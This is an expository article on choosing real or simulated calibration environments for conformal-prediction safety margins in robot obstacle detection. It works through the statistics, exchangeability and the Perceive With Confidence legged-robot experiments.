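# Choosing calibration environments for robots: real scenes and simulated scenes built from real data

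## What a calibration set does and what it guarantees

Robots that move through homes, offices and warehouses increasingly use neural networks to estimate where obstacles are from camera or depth images. These estimates are sometimes wrong, and developers cannot tell from the network alone how large the errors will be in a building that was not in its training data. They therefore run the finished system in a sample of places where they know the true obstacle positions, record the errors, and choose a safety margin large enough to cover most of them. This process is called calibration, and the places are called calibration environments. An environment means one place as the robot encounters it in one episode, including its layout, objects, lighting and any modelled sensor errors.

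Calibration environments can be real rooms or simulated ones, which engineers can build from scans and photographs of real places. Choosing between them is as much a statistical question as a practical one, because the margin's guarantee holds only if the calibration environments are related in a particular way to the ones where the robot will later work. This condition comes from the proof, which is short enough to give in full.

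### From detector errors to a margin

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, worked with a four-legged robot that had to cross rooms full of chairs. Its detector draws a three-dimensional box around each chair it finds. Some boxes are too small or slightly out of place, so part of the chair sticks out, and a planner that relies on the box may steer the robot into that part. The simple remedy is to enlarge every box by the same amount, but that amount is hard to choose. A few centimetres will leave chair legs exposed in many rooms, and two metres will close every passage.

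To find it, Dixit and colleagues give each environment a score, which is the smallest enlargement at which the boxes enclose all the true obstacles from every robot position they sampled. A score of zero or less means that the boxes were already big enough. Because the score is a worst case over the whole environment, each environment yields one score and counts as one calibration unit, however many images the robot takes there.

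Training, calibration and test data must be kept separate. Engineers train the detector on the training data, then compute the scores in calibration environments that were not used for training. The test environments are new ones, either the rooms where the robot will work or another labelled batch that engineers hold back to check the result. Scores from the training rooms would make the margin too small, because a network usually fits its training data better than new data. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) covers a less obvious mistake, in which an engineer compares two trained models' errors on the calibration set and keeps the better model. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the calibration data helped choose the model and the test data did not.

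The method that turns scores into a margin is conformal prediction. It goes back to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, and the version with a separate calibration set to Papadopoulos and co-workers in 2002. The steps are these:

1. Fix the trained detector and the rule for scoring it.
2. Compute the score in each of $N$ calibration environments.
3. Sort the $N$ scores from smallest to largest.
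4. Choose $\varepsilon$, the tolerable share of failures, and take the score at position $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
5. In deployment, enlarge every box by the threshold.

(Step 4 in the main text of *Perceive With Confidence* uses the $k$-th largest score. The paper's appendix sorts the scores in ascending order and so correctly uses the $k$-th smallest.) If $k$ is larger than $N$, no score has that rank and the threshold is infinite. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this happens with eight or fewer environments.

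### The rank argument

Coverage is the share of new environments whose score does not exceed the threshold. The claim is that coverage is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Suppose the new environment's score is sorted together with the $N$ calibration scores, and assume for now that no two are equal. If nothing distinguishes the new environment from the others except that it came last, its score is equally likely to be in any of the $N+1$ positions. The chance that it is among the lowest $k$ is then $k/(N+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$ for the $k$ chosen in step 4.

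The engineer has to fix the threshold before the robot meets the new environment, so the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $N$ calibration scores, while the argument concerns the $k$-th smallest of all $N+1$ scores. The argument still applies because the new score is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the $k$ lowest of the $N+1$. If it is among the $k$ lowest, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold is at least as large as the new score. If it exceeds the threshold, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot be among the $k$ lowest. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

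Here is the calculation for 19 rooms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with invented scores in centimetres, already sorted:

−2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 18, 20, 24, 29, 35, 47, 80

The position is $\lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the margin is the 18th smallest score, 47 cm. A twentieth room is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It fails only if its score falls between 47 and 80 cm (rank 19) or above 80 cm (rank 20), so the margin holds with a probability of 18/20, or exactly 90%.

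The $N+1$ in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. With 20 rooms, an engineer who took the 90th percentile of the scores would pick the 18th, and the coverage would be 18/21, or 85.7%. The correct position is the 19th, which gives 90.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, coverage exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ by at most $1/(N+1)$, so a wide margin from this procedure means that the detector is bad, or at least that it is in a tenth of the rooms.

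### Where exchangeability comes in

The step that needed an assumption was "equally likely to occupy any position". What licenses it is exchangeability: a collection of random quantities is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Here the collection consists of the $N$ calibration environments and the new one. The same fixed scoring rule applies to each, so exchangeable environments give exchangeable scores. (The rule counts as fixed if the training data are independent of the calibration and test environments. It is enough, more generally, that those environments are exchangeable once the training data are given.)

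Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but draws can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose an engineer picks rooms at random from one office building and never picks the same room twice. Each pick changes which rooms are left, so the picks are not independent. They are still exchangeable, which is all the proof requires, because every order of the same rooms has the same probability.

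An engineer who calibrates in the company's tidy show flats and ships to customers' homes loses the guarantee, because a cluttered home has more than a one in twenty chance of scoring worse than all nineteen flats in a calibration set. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) make the same point about cameras in orbit in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. The rank argument does not apply there when the calibration images are synthetic and the test images are real.

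The proof assumes nothing about the detector, so the guarantee holds regardless of the detector's architecture, its accuracy or the shape of its error distribution. It also holds for any calibration set large enough to give a finite threshold. A very poor detector gets the same 90% guarantee as a good one, but it needs a margin so wide that the robot may have nowhere left to go.

The scoring rule affects how useful the margin is, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in putting the method to use. A plain error score gives the same margin everywhere. An alternative is to divide each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty and find the threshold of these ratios. Multiplying that threshold by the uncertainty estimate in deployment gives a margin that is wider where the estimate is higher. Coverage is at least 90% with either score, provided the environments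 are exchangeable.

### An average over calibration sets, or the set in hand

The 90% in the example is a marginal guarantee, which means it averages over both which 19 rooms went into the calibration set and which room came next. A manufacturer, however, calibrates once and then ships the same 47 cm to every customer. If the 19 rooms happened to be easy ones, 47 cm is too little to achieve 90%, and this affects every robot sold.

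Dixit and colleagues raise this problem and instead use a dataset-conditional guarantee from Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). This guarantee depends on how far a threshold's true coverage can differ from its average. If the environments are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution (a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1) with parameters $k$ and $N+1-k$. This is because each score can be replaced by the share of the deployment distribution at or below it. The new scores are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the threshold's new value equals its true coverage. The true coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $N$ uniform numbers, which has this Beta distribution.

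For 19 rooms and $k = 18$, the true coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The chance that it is below 90% is 42%, the chance that it is below 80% is about 8%, and the chance that it is below 70% is 1%.

To fix this, the engineer takes the threshold from a higher position in the sorted list. The engineer chooses a second tolerance, $\delta$, and raises $k$ until the Beta distribution puts no more than $\delta$ of its probability below $1-\varepsilon$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of new environments. Statisticians often call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee (*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, 2022). Dixit and colleagues set $1-\delta$ at 0.99. The calculation for a coverage target of 90% follows.

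| Calibration environments | Position for the marginal guarantee | Standard deviation of true coverage at that position | Position for 90% coverage with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th | 6.5 points | none |
| 44 | 41st | 4.2 points | 44th |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 97th |
| 400 | 361st | 1.5 points | 374th |

With fewer than 44 environments, even the largest score in the set is not a safe enough margin, because the chance that all the calibration environments came from the easiest 90% is above 1%. With 400, the extra confidence moves the margin 13 places up the list of scores. How many centimetres that adds depends on how quickly the scores climb near the top. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of environments, so halving it takes four times as many.

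The dataset-conditional guarantee also requires more than exchangeability. If a building has exactly 20 rooms, we can calibrate in 19 of them, chosen at random, and send the robot into the one that is left. The 20 rooms are exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee holds at 90%. But the 19 calibration rooms determine which room is left, and the margin either suffices there or does not. In one draw out of ten it does not, and the coverage given that calibration set is zero. The Beta calculation assumes that the rooms are drawn independently from one distribution, and anyone who wants the dataset-conditional guarantee has to justify that assumption.

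Reported results vary by more than the Beta spread, because researchers measure a calibrated system's success rate in a limited number of test environments, which adds binomial noise. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which applies the method in engineering statistics, the added noise becomes negligible with a million or more test points, far more than robot trials ever have. A robot whose true coverage is 90% has about a 7% chance of failing in six or more of 30 test rooms. A result from 30 rooms is therefore weak evidence, whether it is 80% and suggests the guarantee has broken or 90% and suggests it has held.

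### A single room

Neither guarantee establishes whether the robot is safe in a particular customer's kitchen, because the 90% is a frequency across rooms in the deployment distribution. In any one room, with the detector and margin fixed, 47 cm is either enough or not, apart from the effect of sensor noise.

Coverage also need not be even across rooms. If a fifth of the rooms are kitchens, the robot can have 98% coverage in the other rooms and 58% in kitchens and still have 90% overall. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) treats coverage given the input separately from coverage given the calibration set, and bounds how uneven coverage can be. Its simplest tool is Markov's inequality, which implies that if the average failure rate is 10%, at most a fifth of cases can have a failure rate of 50% or more.

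More calibration data would not turn a guarantee of average coverage into a guarantee for each case. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees $1-\varepsilon$ coverage at every value of a continuously varying input, whatever the distribution, its prediction intervals must be infinitely long with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is because the calibration data almost never include any given exact value, so they cannot rule out that the model is badly wrong there.

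An engineer can get coverage within each group of environments by choosing the groups beforehand, say kitchens, bedrooms and corridors, and computing a separate threshold for each from its own calibration environments. Exchangeability then guarantees at least 90% coverage in every group. Splitting the calibration set quickly leaves few environments in each group, though, and a group with fewer than nine has no finite threshold at the 90% level.

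## A legged robot calibrated in simulated rooms and tested in a real one

Dixit and colleagues (Conference on Robot Learning, 2024) computed the safety margin for a chair-avoiding robot entirely in simulated rooms, then tested the robot in a real one. A longer journal version of *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) adds a faster robot, a second perception model and more simulations.

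The robot is a Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped. Its depth camera has a 70-degree field of view and works at distances from 1 to 5 metres. The camera produces a cloud of three-dimensional points, and a pre-trained neural network called 3DETR predicts the boxes from these points. The robot keeps the 15 most likely boxes, and a planner looks for a route between them.

### One margin for every viewpoint

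A detector's errors depend on where the robot stands. It may outline a chair well from the front and leave the back legs exposed from the side. This is why the score is a worst case over robot positions. In symbols, let $S$ be the fixed list of sampled positions, $X_s$ the floor area that the obstacles visible from position $s$ really occupy, and $\hat X_s(q)$ the area inside the boxes after every side has moved outwards by $q$. The score of the environment is

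$$U = \max_{s \in S}\; \min\{\, q : X_s \subseteq \hat X_s(q) \,\}$$

The score at position $s$ counts only the obstacles visible from $s$. If one chair hides another, the planner has to deal with the hidden one. The planner divides the floor into occupied, free and unknown areas, keeps the robot inside the free area, and rejects any movement that would make a later collision unavoidable.

A simpler method would average the errors over positions, but that requires knowing how often the robot will be at each one. An engineer could estimate this by driving the robot around with the uncalibrated detector, then compute a margin from the recorded errors. But enlarging the boxes by that margin would change the planner's routes, and the robot would see chairs from positions that were rare in the recordings. Repeating the recording with the larger boxes would give a new margin, which would change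 the routes again. Mei and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. It can invalidate a margin even if the calibration rooms match the deployment rooms perfectly.

The worst-case score does not depend on how often the robot visits each position. If a new room's score is at or below the threshold, then for every position in $S$, the enlarged boxes contain the obstacles visible from there, so a planner that stays in the free area cannot hit a chair, whatever route it takes. The limit on the share of badly perceived rooms is therefore also a limit on the share of rooms with a collision, and engineers can change the planner without calibrating again. This step assumes that the chairs stand still, that the robot knows its own position and that the planner has an adequate model of how the robot moves.

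The proof also assumes that the sampled positions are dense enough. Dixit and colleagues used 2,000 positions per room and had the planner build its routes from the same list. In an 8 by 8 metre room, evenly spread positions would be about 18 cm apart. A walking robot also takes measurements between them, where the proof does not strictly apply.

### Changing the planner

Dixit and colleagues tested whether the choice of route matters in practice by changing one setting of the planner. When the goal is out of sight, the planner picks an intermediate target by adding the cost of getting there to the distance that would remain. They ran the robot once with equal weights and once with ten times the weight on the remaining distance. They then compared their margin with a baseline that also uses conformal prediction but limits the misdetection rate averaged over rooms and positions.

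A run counts as a misdetection if, at any point, the robot's map shows free floor where a chair stands. The divergence in the table measures how much the positions the robot visited differ from those sampled for calibration, and zero means no difference.

| Margin | Weight on remaining distance | Divergence | Misdetections | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over positions | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
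| Averaged over positions | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst case over positions | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case over positions | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

The worst-case margin stayed well within the 15% tolerance under both settings, while the averaged margin far exceeded it. The baseline's collisions fell from 14% to 2%, although the paper's text describes a rise. A chair missing from the map causes a collision only if the robot's route goes through it, so collisions and misdetections need not rise and fall together.

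It is less clear that the changed routes caused the baseline's failures. Its misdetections rose by ten percentage points, and two independent sets of 100 rooms would differ by that much by chance about one time in seven. The baseline also has a handicap unrelated to routes, because its 15% applies to single views while the test counts a whole run as failed after one bad view. If each view independently had a 15% chance of a misdetection, a run of ten views would contain at least one 80% of the time. Views of the same room are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but this effect could still account for much of the 54%. The case for taking the worst viewpoint therefore rests mainly on the proof.

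### The simulated rooms

Mei and colleagues write that the calibration environments have to be representative of the deployment environments, and can be either "real-world environments" or "simulation environments using real-world data". Their reason is "to ensure sufficient variation in environmental factors", which they list as the geometry and locations of obstacles and the lighting.

The legged robot's calibration set consists of 400 rooms in the physics simulator PyBullet, each 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs placed at random. With 2,000 positions per room, the set has 800,000 views, each with a known correct answer. That is too many to collect by hand in real rooms.

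The chairs come from 3D-FRONT, a public dataset of furnished rooms. Professional designers made its furniture models rather than scanning chairs in use. Mei and colleagues describe them as models of real pieces of furniture, so they count as real data in a loose sense, but the layouts do not, because a program placed the chairs at random. The rooms also contain no tables, shelves or cables. Little in the simulation comes from the real world beyond a wide variety of chair shapes.

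The method can also treat sensor errors as part of the environment. Each simulated room would then have its own set of errors, one for every position, and these could grow with distance or be similar at neighbouring positions, as they often are with real depth cameras. Errors that change over time at a single position are harder to include. Mei and colleagues present this treatment of sensor errors as an extension, but they describe no noise model for the simulated rooms in their experiments. Instead, they rely on the detector's use of depth measurements, which earlier robot studies had found to keep the sim-to-real gap (the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the real world) small.

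The tolerance was $\varepsilon = 0.15$. For 400 rooms and 99% confidence, the Beta calculation in the previous section puts the threshold at the 357th smallest score. The boxes needed a larger margin in the other 43 simulated rooms. This threshold implies an average coverage of 89%, above the guaranteed 85%.

The resulting threshold was 0.73 m, though an appendix gives 0.75 m and the journal version uses both figures. The averaged baseline was 0.05 m in the simulations and 0.02 m on the hardware.

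A margin of 0.73 m turns a perfectly fitting box around a 60 cm chair into one about 2 m across, and two such boxes can block a passage that a robot would easily fit through. The robot deals with this by combining views. If the margin is large enough for the room, the real chair lies inside the enlarged box from every position, and so inside the area where all the boxes overlap. The robot keeps only this overlap as occupied and adds the rest to the free area. In one simulated run that Mei and colleagues illustrate, the occupied area shrinks substantially within a few updates.

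Combining views in this way is safe only if all of them are right at once, which the worst-case score provides. With the averaged margin, one bad view can remove part of a real chair from the overlap, and later views cannot restore it because the occupied area never grows.

Engineers can shrink the margin by improving the detector first. Mei and colleagues trained 3DETR further on 100 extra simulated rooms, and the threshold fell from 0.75 to 0.65 m. They also tried taking the training rooms out of the calibration set, which creates a trade-off:

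| Rooms for further training | Rooms for calibration | Threshold | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

The detector in the last row had the most training but the widest margin, because it was calibrated in only 100 rooms. With that many rooms, 99% confidence requires the 94th smallest score, which is further toward the worst rooms than the 357th smallest of 400.

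The number of sampled positions had less effect on the threshold, which was 0.71 m with 1,050 positions, 0.69 m with 1,500 and 0.75 m with 2,000. Adding positions to an existing list cannot lower the worst case, so the drop at 1,500 suggests that each test used a new list (or new rooms). The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 47% with 1,050 positions to 90% with 2,000. Mei and colleagues suspect that the planner has trouble finding a route when it has few positions to choose from.

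### Results in simulation

The robot with the worst-case margin had no collisions in 100 new rooms made by the same random generator as the calibration rooms. It reached the goal in about 90% of them, slightly less often than the baselines. The shared generator makes the new rooms exchangeable with the calibration rooms by construction, so the test evaluates the method itself rather than the choice of rooms.

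Zero collisions is weak evidence of a good margin, because collisions in these rooms are rare even with a poor one. When Mei and colleagues varied the tolerance between 5% and 20%, the averaged baseline avoided collisions in 95 to 99 rooms out of 100, although its misdetection rate exceeded the tolerance every time. They also tried enlarging each box more when the detector's confidence was lower. With this method, the robot collided in only 3% of rooms, but its map was wrong at some point in 67% of them, compared with 7% for the worst-case margin in the same comparison.

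Misdetections are therefore the more informative measure, though the figures vary between tables. The worst-case margin has a misdetection rate of 7% in the comparison just described and 0% in the planner test, for what appears to be the same configuration. Both are below the 15% tolerance. The averaged baseline's collision rate at that tolerance is 1% in one table and 14% in another, so small differences between methods in these tables do not mean much.

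The team also placed a single chair directly between the start and the goal so that errors would be more likely to affect safety. The averaged baseline and the uncorrected detector both fell short of 85% safety, while Mei and colleagues report that their method remained safe. They do not say whether they recalibrated for this layout. The guarantee would require it, because a room with one chair in the way is not a random draw from rooms with one to five scattered chairs.

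### Results in the real room

For the hardware test, the team put real chairs in an 8 by 8 metre room and gave the robot 60 seconds to cross it. They used 30 layouts, each with four to eight chairs. The eight chair designs had not appeared in training or calibration. Some layouts were random, while others had clusters of chairs, hidden chairs, a hidden goal or passages about 1.8 m wide, which the margin narrowed to roughly 0.4 m. A motion-capture system recorded the chairs' actual positions. The robot ran each method once in every layout, at an average speed of 0.4 m/s.

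With the margin from simulation, the robot was safe in 90% of the trials. The baseline collided with a chair in half of the trials, and its map contained a misdetection in every trial. Mei and colleagues report that the worst-case margin reduced misdetections by 93.3%, which leaves misdetections in 2 of the 30 trials.

| | Simulated rooms (100) | Real layouts (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, misdetections | 0% or 7% | 7% |
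| Worst-case margin, collisions | 0% | 10% |
| Averaged margin, misdetections | 54% | 100% |
| Averaged margin, collisions | 14% | 50% |

(The baseline's simulated figures are those from the planner test with equal weights.)

The difference between the two methods on hardware is too large to be due to chance. It is much less certain that the robot achieves the promised 85% safety rate. If 27 of 30 trials were safe, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 73% to 98%, which includes rates well below 85% as well as rates above it. A robot with a true rate of 80% would have at least 27 safe trials out of 30 about one time in eight.

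The guarantee does not formally apply to these 30 layouts, because the researchers arranged them by hand, partly to be difficult, and used four to eight chairs per room, compared with one to five in the calibration rooms. More chairs give the detector more chances to make a large error, so the test was probably harder than the calibration. The 90% result is therefore encouraging, but it shows only that the margin was somewhat larger than necessary in this setting.

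All 30 layouts also used the same room, floor and robot, so the sample size is 30 for chair positions but one for anything that varies between buildings. For example, a reflective floor or a large window that interfered with the depth camera would have affected either all the trials or none of them.

Mei and colleagues write that calibrating in realistic and diverse simulated environments keeps the detector's performance similar in simulation and on hardware. The baseline's results suggest otherwise. It uses the same detector with a small margin, and it had misdetections in about half the simulated rooms but in every real layout. Most of this change didn't show up with the worst-case margin, because 0.73 m is enough to absorb a good deal of extra error. Even so, collisions with that margin rose from 0 in 100 simulated trials to 3 in 30 real ones. If the true collision rates were equal, there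 would be about a 1% chance of all three collisions falling in the real trials.

The published results are not enough to separate the possible causes, which include the larger number of chairs, the narrow passages and the errors of a real depth camera. Three trials had a collision but only two had a misdetection, so the robot hit a chair at least once while its map was correct. The fault in that trial must lie in the planning, the position estimate or the walking, none of which the calibration measured. The calibration did measure misdetections, and 28 of the 30 trials had none, which gives an interval of about 78% to 99% for the rate of correct trials.

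### A faster robot and rotated chairs

The journal version repeats the hardware test at 1.5 m/s in 15 new layouts with six chairs each. The team kept the old threshold, reasoning that the score depends on the robot's position, not its speed. This is sound as long as speed does not change the measurements, for instance through motion blur.

The robot collided in three of the 15 fast trials (20%) and reached the goal in 53.3%. The baseline collided in 66.7% and reached the goal in 33.3%. The robot's collision rate is above the promised 15%, but a robot with a true rate of 15% would have three or more collisions in 15 trials about 40% of the time. Recording the true chair positions would have slowed the robot down, so the team logged only collisions and arrivals. Nobody can tell from these data whether the robot collided because the detector failed or because it could not stop in time.

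The most useful addition for anyone choosing calibration rooms is a simulation with rotated chairs. In the original rooms, the chairs stood square to the walls. When Mei and colleagues generated 300 new calibration rooms with chairs turned at random angles, the threshold for the same box detector rose from 0.75 m to 1.10 m. The number of sampled positions also changed, to 812, but it is unclear whether this was an increase, because the paper gives the original number as 400 in its main text and 2,000 in an appendix. In the earlier test, changing the number of positions moved the threshold by only a few centimetres, so the rotation is the more likely cause of most of the 35 cm rise.

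With a margin of 1.10 m, the robot often got stuck because it had too little free space. The team switched to a different perception model, NU-MCC, which fills in the hidden parts of objects and predicts how far each point in space is from the nearest surface. Calibration sets the predicted distance below which the robot treats a point as occupied, so the occupied area follows the chair's shape instead of a box. In 100 simulated rooms with rotated chairs, this improved the rate of reaching the goal by 40% or 46% (the paper gives both figures) and kept collisions and misdetections below 15%.

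In the real room, the robot used boxes and the 0.73 m threshold, which came from simulated rooms with no rotated chairs. The calibration set therefore did not cover any real chair that stood at an angle, and the simulations suggest that such chairs need a margin about 50% larger.

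## What must match: sampling, geometry and obstacle placement

The legged robot's simulated rooms differed from the team's test room in many ways besides the angled chairs. Some differences are harmless, such as wall colour when the detector uses only depth measurements. To identify the harmful ones, engineers can check each difference against the assumptions of the rank argument.

### Scores have to match

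The rank argument depends only on the environments' scores, so a calibration set is representative if its scores are exchangeable with those the system will get in deployment. For independent draws, this means the scores have the same distribution in calibration and deployment.

Two invented simulations show that visual realism has little to do with whether a calibrated threshold works in real homes. In the first, the chairs are grey blocks on four sticks and the walls are blank, but the detector works from depth, and its errors have exactly the same distribution as in real homes. A margin of 47 cm is too small in a tenth of the rooms in both, so a 47 cm threshold from this simulation gives the intended 90% coverage in real homes. In the second, the images look like photographs, but the simulated depth camera picks up every chair leg, while the real one misses some. The detector therefore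 errs less in this simulation, and the threshold comes out at 30 cm. If a quarter of real homes need more than 30 cm, the actual coverage is 75% instead of 90%.

The definition is specific to one detector and one scoring rule. If the engineers replace the depth-based detector with one that uses colour images, the grey blocks may stop being representative even though the rooms are the same. Environments that matched in everything the sensors can detect would be representative for any detector, but no simulation achieves that.

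A margin can be safe even if the calibration rooms aren't representative of the deployment rooms. Coverage is at least as high as promised if, for every possible margin, the share of rooms that need a wider one is at least as large in calibration as in deployment. The drawback is a wider margin than necessary, which leaves the robot less free floor.

Diversity alone does not make a calibration set representative, because the proportions of each kind of environment must also match those in deployment. Suppose a margin is too small in 37% of kitchens and 7% of other rooms. The failure rate at this margin is 10% on a calibration set in which one room in ten is a kitchen, but 25% for a robot that spends 60% of its episodes in kitchens.

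The calibration set does not have to contain every hard case. If one room in a thousand has a mirrored wall that makes the detector fail, about two out of three calibration sets of 400 rooms will contain no such room. The guarantee still holds, because it already allows for the chance that the new room is of a kind missing from the calibration set. Adding a mirrored room on purpose would overstate how common such rooms are. But a 90% guarantee is compatible with failure in every mirrored room, so if a collision there would be especially dangerous, engineers have to test mirrored rooms separately.

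Engineers can't check whether this definition is met without knowing the true obstacle positions in a sample of deployment rooms. Until they have that data, they can only reason about what produces the scores, starting with how they picked the rooms.

### Four hundred rooms in one building

Suppose an engineer calibrates in 400 rooms of one office building and ships the robot to other buildings. The rooms probably share a floor covering, a window type and a furniture supplier. In the extreme case, every room in a building has the same score, so the engineer has measured one score 400 times, and a room in another building will exceed it half the time.

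Real rooms differ within a building, so the loss is usually smaller. Survey statisticians describe it with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if rooms in the same building are no more alike than rooms in different ones and 1 if they are identical. For estimating the share of rooms in which a given margin is too small, $n$ rooms in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

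independent rooms. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 400 rooms in one building are worth about 10, and further rooms in that building could never raise this above 10. Twenty rooms in each of 20 buildings are worth about 138.

Formally, the new room is not exchangeable with the pooled rooms. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) makes this point for any data in which at least one group contributes several observations. Two calibration rooms from the same building resemble each other, so swapping one of them with the new room would break up that pair and change the joint distribution.

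Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give a weaker condition that suits such data, called hierarchical exchangeability. The buildings have to be exchangeable with each other, and the rooms within each building have to be exchangeable too. Under this condition, an engineer can use all the rooms if the threshold gives equal weight to each building. With $K$ calibration buildings, $N_k$ rooms in building $k$ and scores $U_{k,i}$, the threshold is

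$$T=\min\Big\{t:\ \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\#\{i:\,U_{k,i}\le t\}}{N_k}\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Each building has a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, which its rooms share equally. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ belongs to the new building, whose scores are unknown, so the method treats them as infinitely large. If the weights of the known scores add up to less than $1-\varepsilon$, the threshold is infinite.

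The proof extends the rank argument. If the engineer also knew the new building's scores and included them with their proper weight, a room picked at random from a building picked at random would score at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Hierarchical exchangeability makes the new room equivalent to such a pick. Replacing the new building's unknown scores with infinity can only raise the threshold, so coverage stays at or above $1-\varepsilon$. Lee and Barber's group also proves that coverage exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ by at most $2/(K+1)$ if scores from different buildings are never equal.

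With one building, half the weight is at infinity, so no coverage target above 50% has a finite threshold, however many rooms the building has. A 90% target requires at least nine buildings. At that target, the threshold for 20 buildings with 20 rooms each is the 378th smallest of the 400 scores, whereas for 400 independent rooms it is the 361st. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that this makes the method conservative when there are few groups.

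A simpler option is to pick one room at random from each building and discard the rest. The ordinary method then applies, but the engineer loses most of the data.

Either way, the guarantee is an average over buildings, and a customer whose building is unlike the others may see the robot fail in most rooms. Mallick and colleagues offer a partial remedy that uses a few observations from the new group, such as four rooms that an installer measures in the customer's building. The engineer cannot just add all four rooms to the calibration set, because the installer chose that number without regard to how many rooms the other buildings contributed. The method picks one of the larger calibration buildings at random, treats the new building as if it had the same number of rooms, and removes the picked building from the calibration set. It then uses half of the installer's rooms to adapt the score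 to the building and adds the other half to the calibration data.

The method keeps the coverage guarantee as long as the number of rooms measured in a building is unrelated to how hard the building is for the detector. An engineer who measures extra rooms wherever the detector struggles would violate this condition. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on incomes from the American Community Survey, so its value for robots is still unknown.

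### Frames, runs and episodes

Video causes the same problem on a shorter timescale. A camera at 30 frames per second takes 18,000 pictures in ten minutes, but they show the same few rooms, and each is nearly identical to the one before. An engineer who treats them as 18,000 environments will get a threshold that looks very precise but may be far off in another building.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, handle dependence between successive moments by computing one score per run. Their two-armed robots handle cables in a data centre, and a neural network predicts what the cameras will show next. The network's uncertainty rises when something unusual happens. They smooth this signal over time, take its maximum over the run and set an alarm threshold from the maxima of normal runs. Moments within a run can then depend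 on each other to any degree, as long as whole runs are exchangeable. Ward and colleagues warn that even this fails when the surroundings or the operators' behaviour change, hardware wears out or sensors drift. Runs on the same robot in the same hall are also grouped data, so one score per run does not by itself allow conclusions about other halls.

Random sampling from a fixed collection has a similar limit. *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a robot that searches homes for an object such as a bed. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, rates the robot's possible moves, and calibration sets the lowest rating at which the robot should still consider a move. The calibration set has 500 simulated episodes, each with a randomly chosen home, starting point and target. These episodes are exchangeable with another episode drawn the same way from the same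 collection of homes. For a home outside the collection, the number of different homes matters more than the number of episodes.

The hardware test had 24 trials in two apartments. Chen and colleagues describe both as standard apartments that "are considered in-distribution" with the simulated homes, and they acknowledge that the guarantee relies on exchangeability between the two. They do not test this assumption, and the trials could hardly have done so, because the sample size is only two for anything that varies between homes.

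### Who controls the robot

A calibration set can have the right rooms and objects and still be unrepresentative if the robot's own policy wasn't in control during recording. This is a risk for robots that learn by imitation, because their developers already have recordings of successful demonstrations from training and may be tempted to calibrate on them.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot behaves erratically. In the tests, the robot plans 16 actions ahead, carries out the first four or eight, and plans again. The monitor measures how much consecutive plans disagree where they overlap and adds up the disagreement over the run. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of these totals in the robot's own successful runs, with 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. With at least 19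 runs, this guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% on further successful runs from the same distribution, so the 10 real runs are too few. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches.

A threshold set from the demonstrations would probably cause more false alarms. An expert's run stays close to the ideal path, while the robot drifts a little, corrects itself and encounters situations the expert never did. The robot also learned from those demonstrations, so its errors on them are likely to be unusually small. Both effects would lower the threshold, so successful robot runs could look like failures. Calibrating a mobile robot on video from a person walking through a building with a camera at eye level would be an equivalent mistake.

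It is safer to calibrate on the robot's own runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses successful runs to set the threshold of a monitor for surgical robots. For a mobile robot, it would be a mistake to calibrate on video from a person walking through a building with a camera at eye level.

### Object shape and room size

The legged robot's score is a worst case, so one badly fitted part of one chair can determine it for the whole room. The score is therefore sensitive to details of shape that hardly affect a detector's average accuracy.

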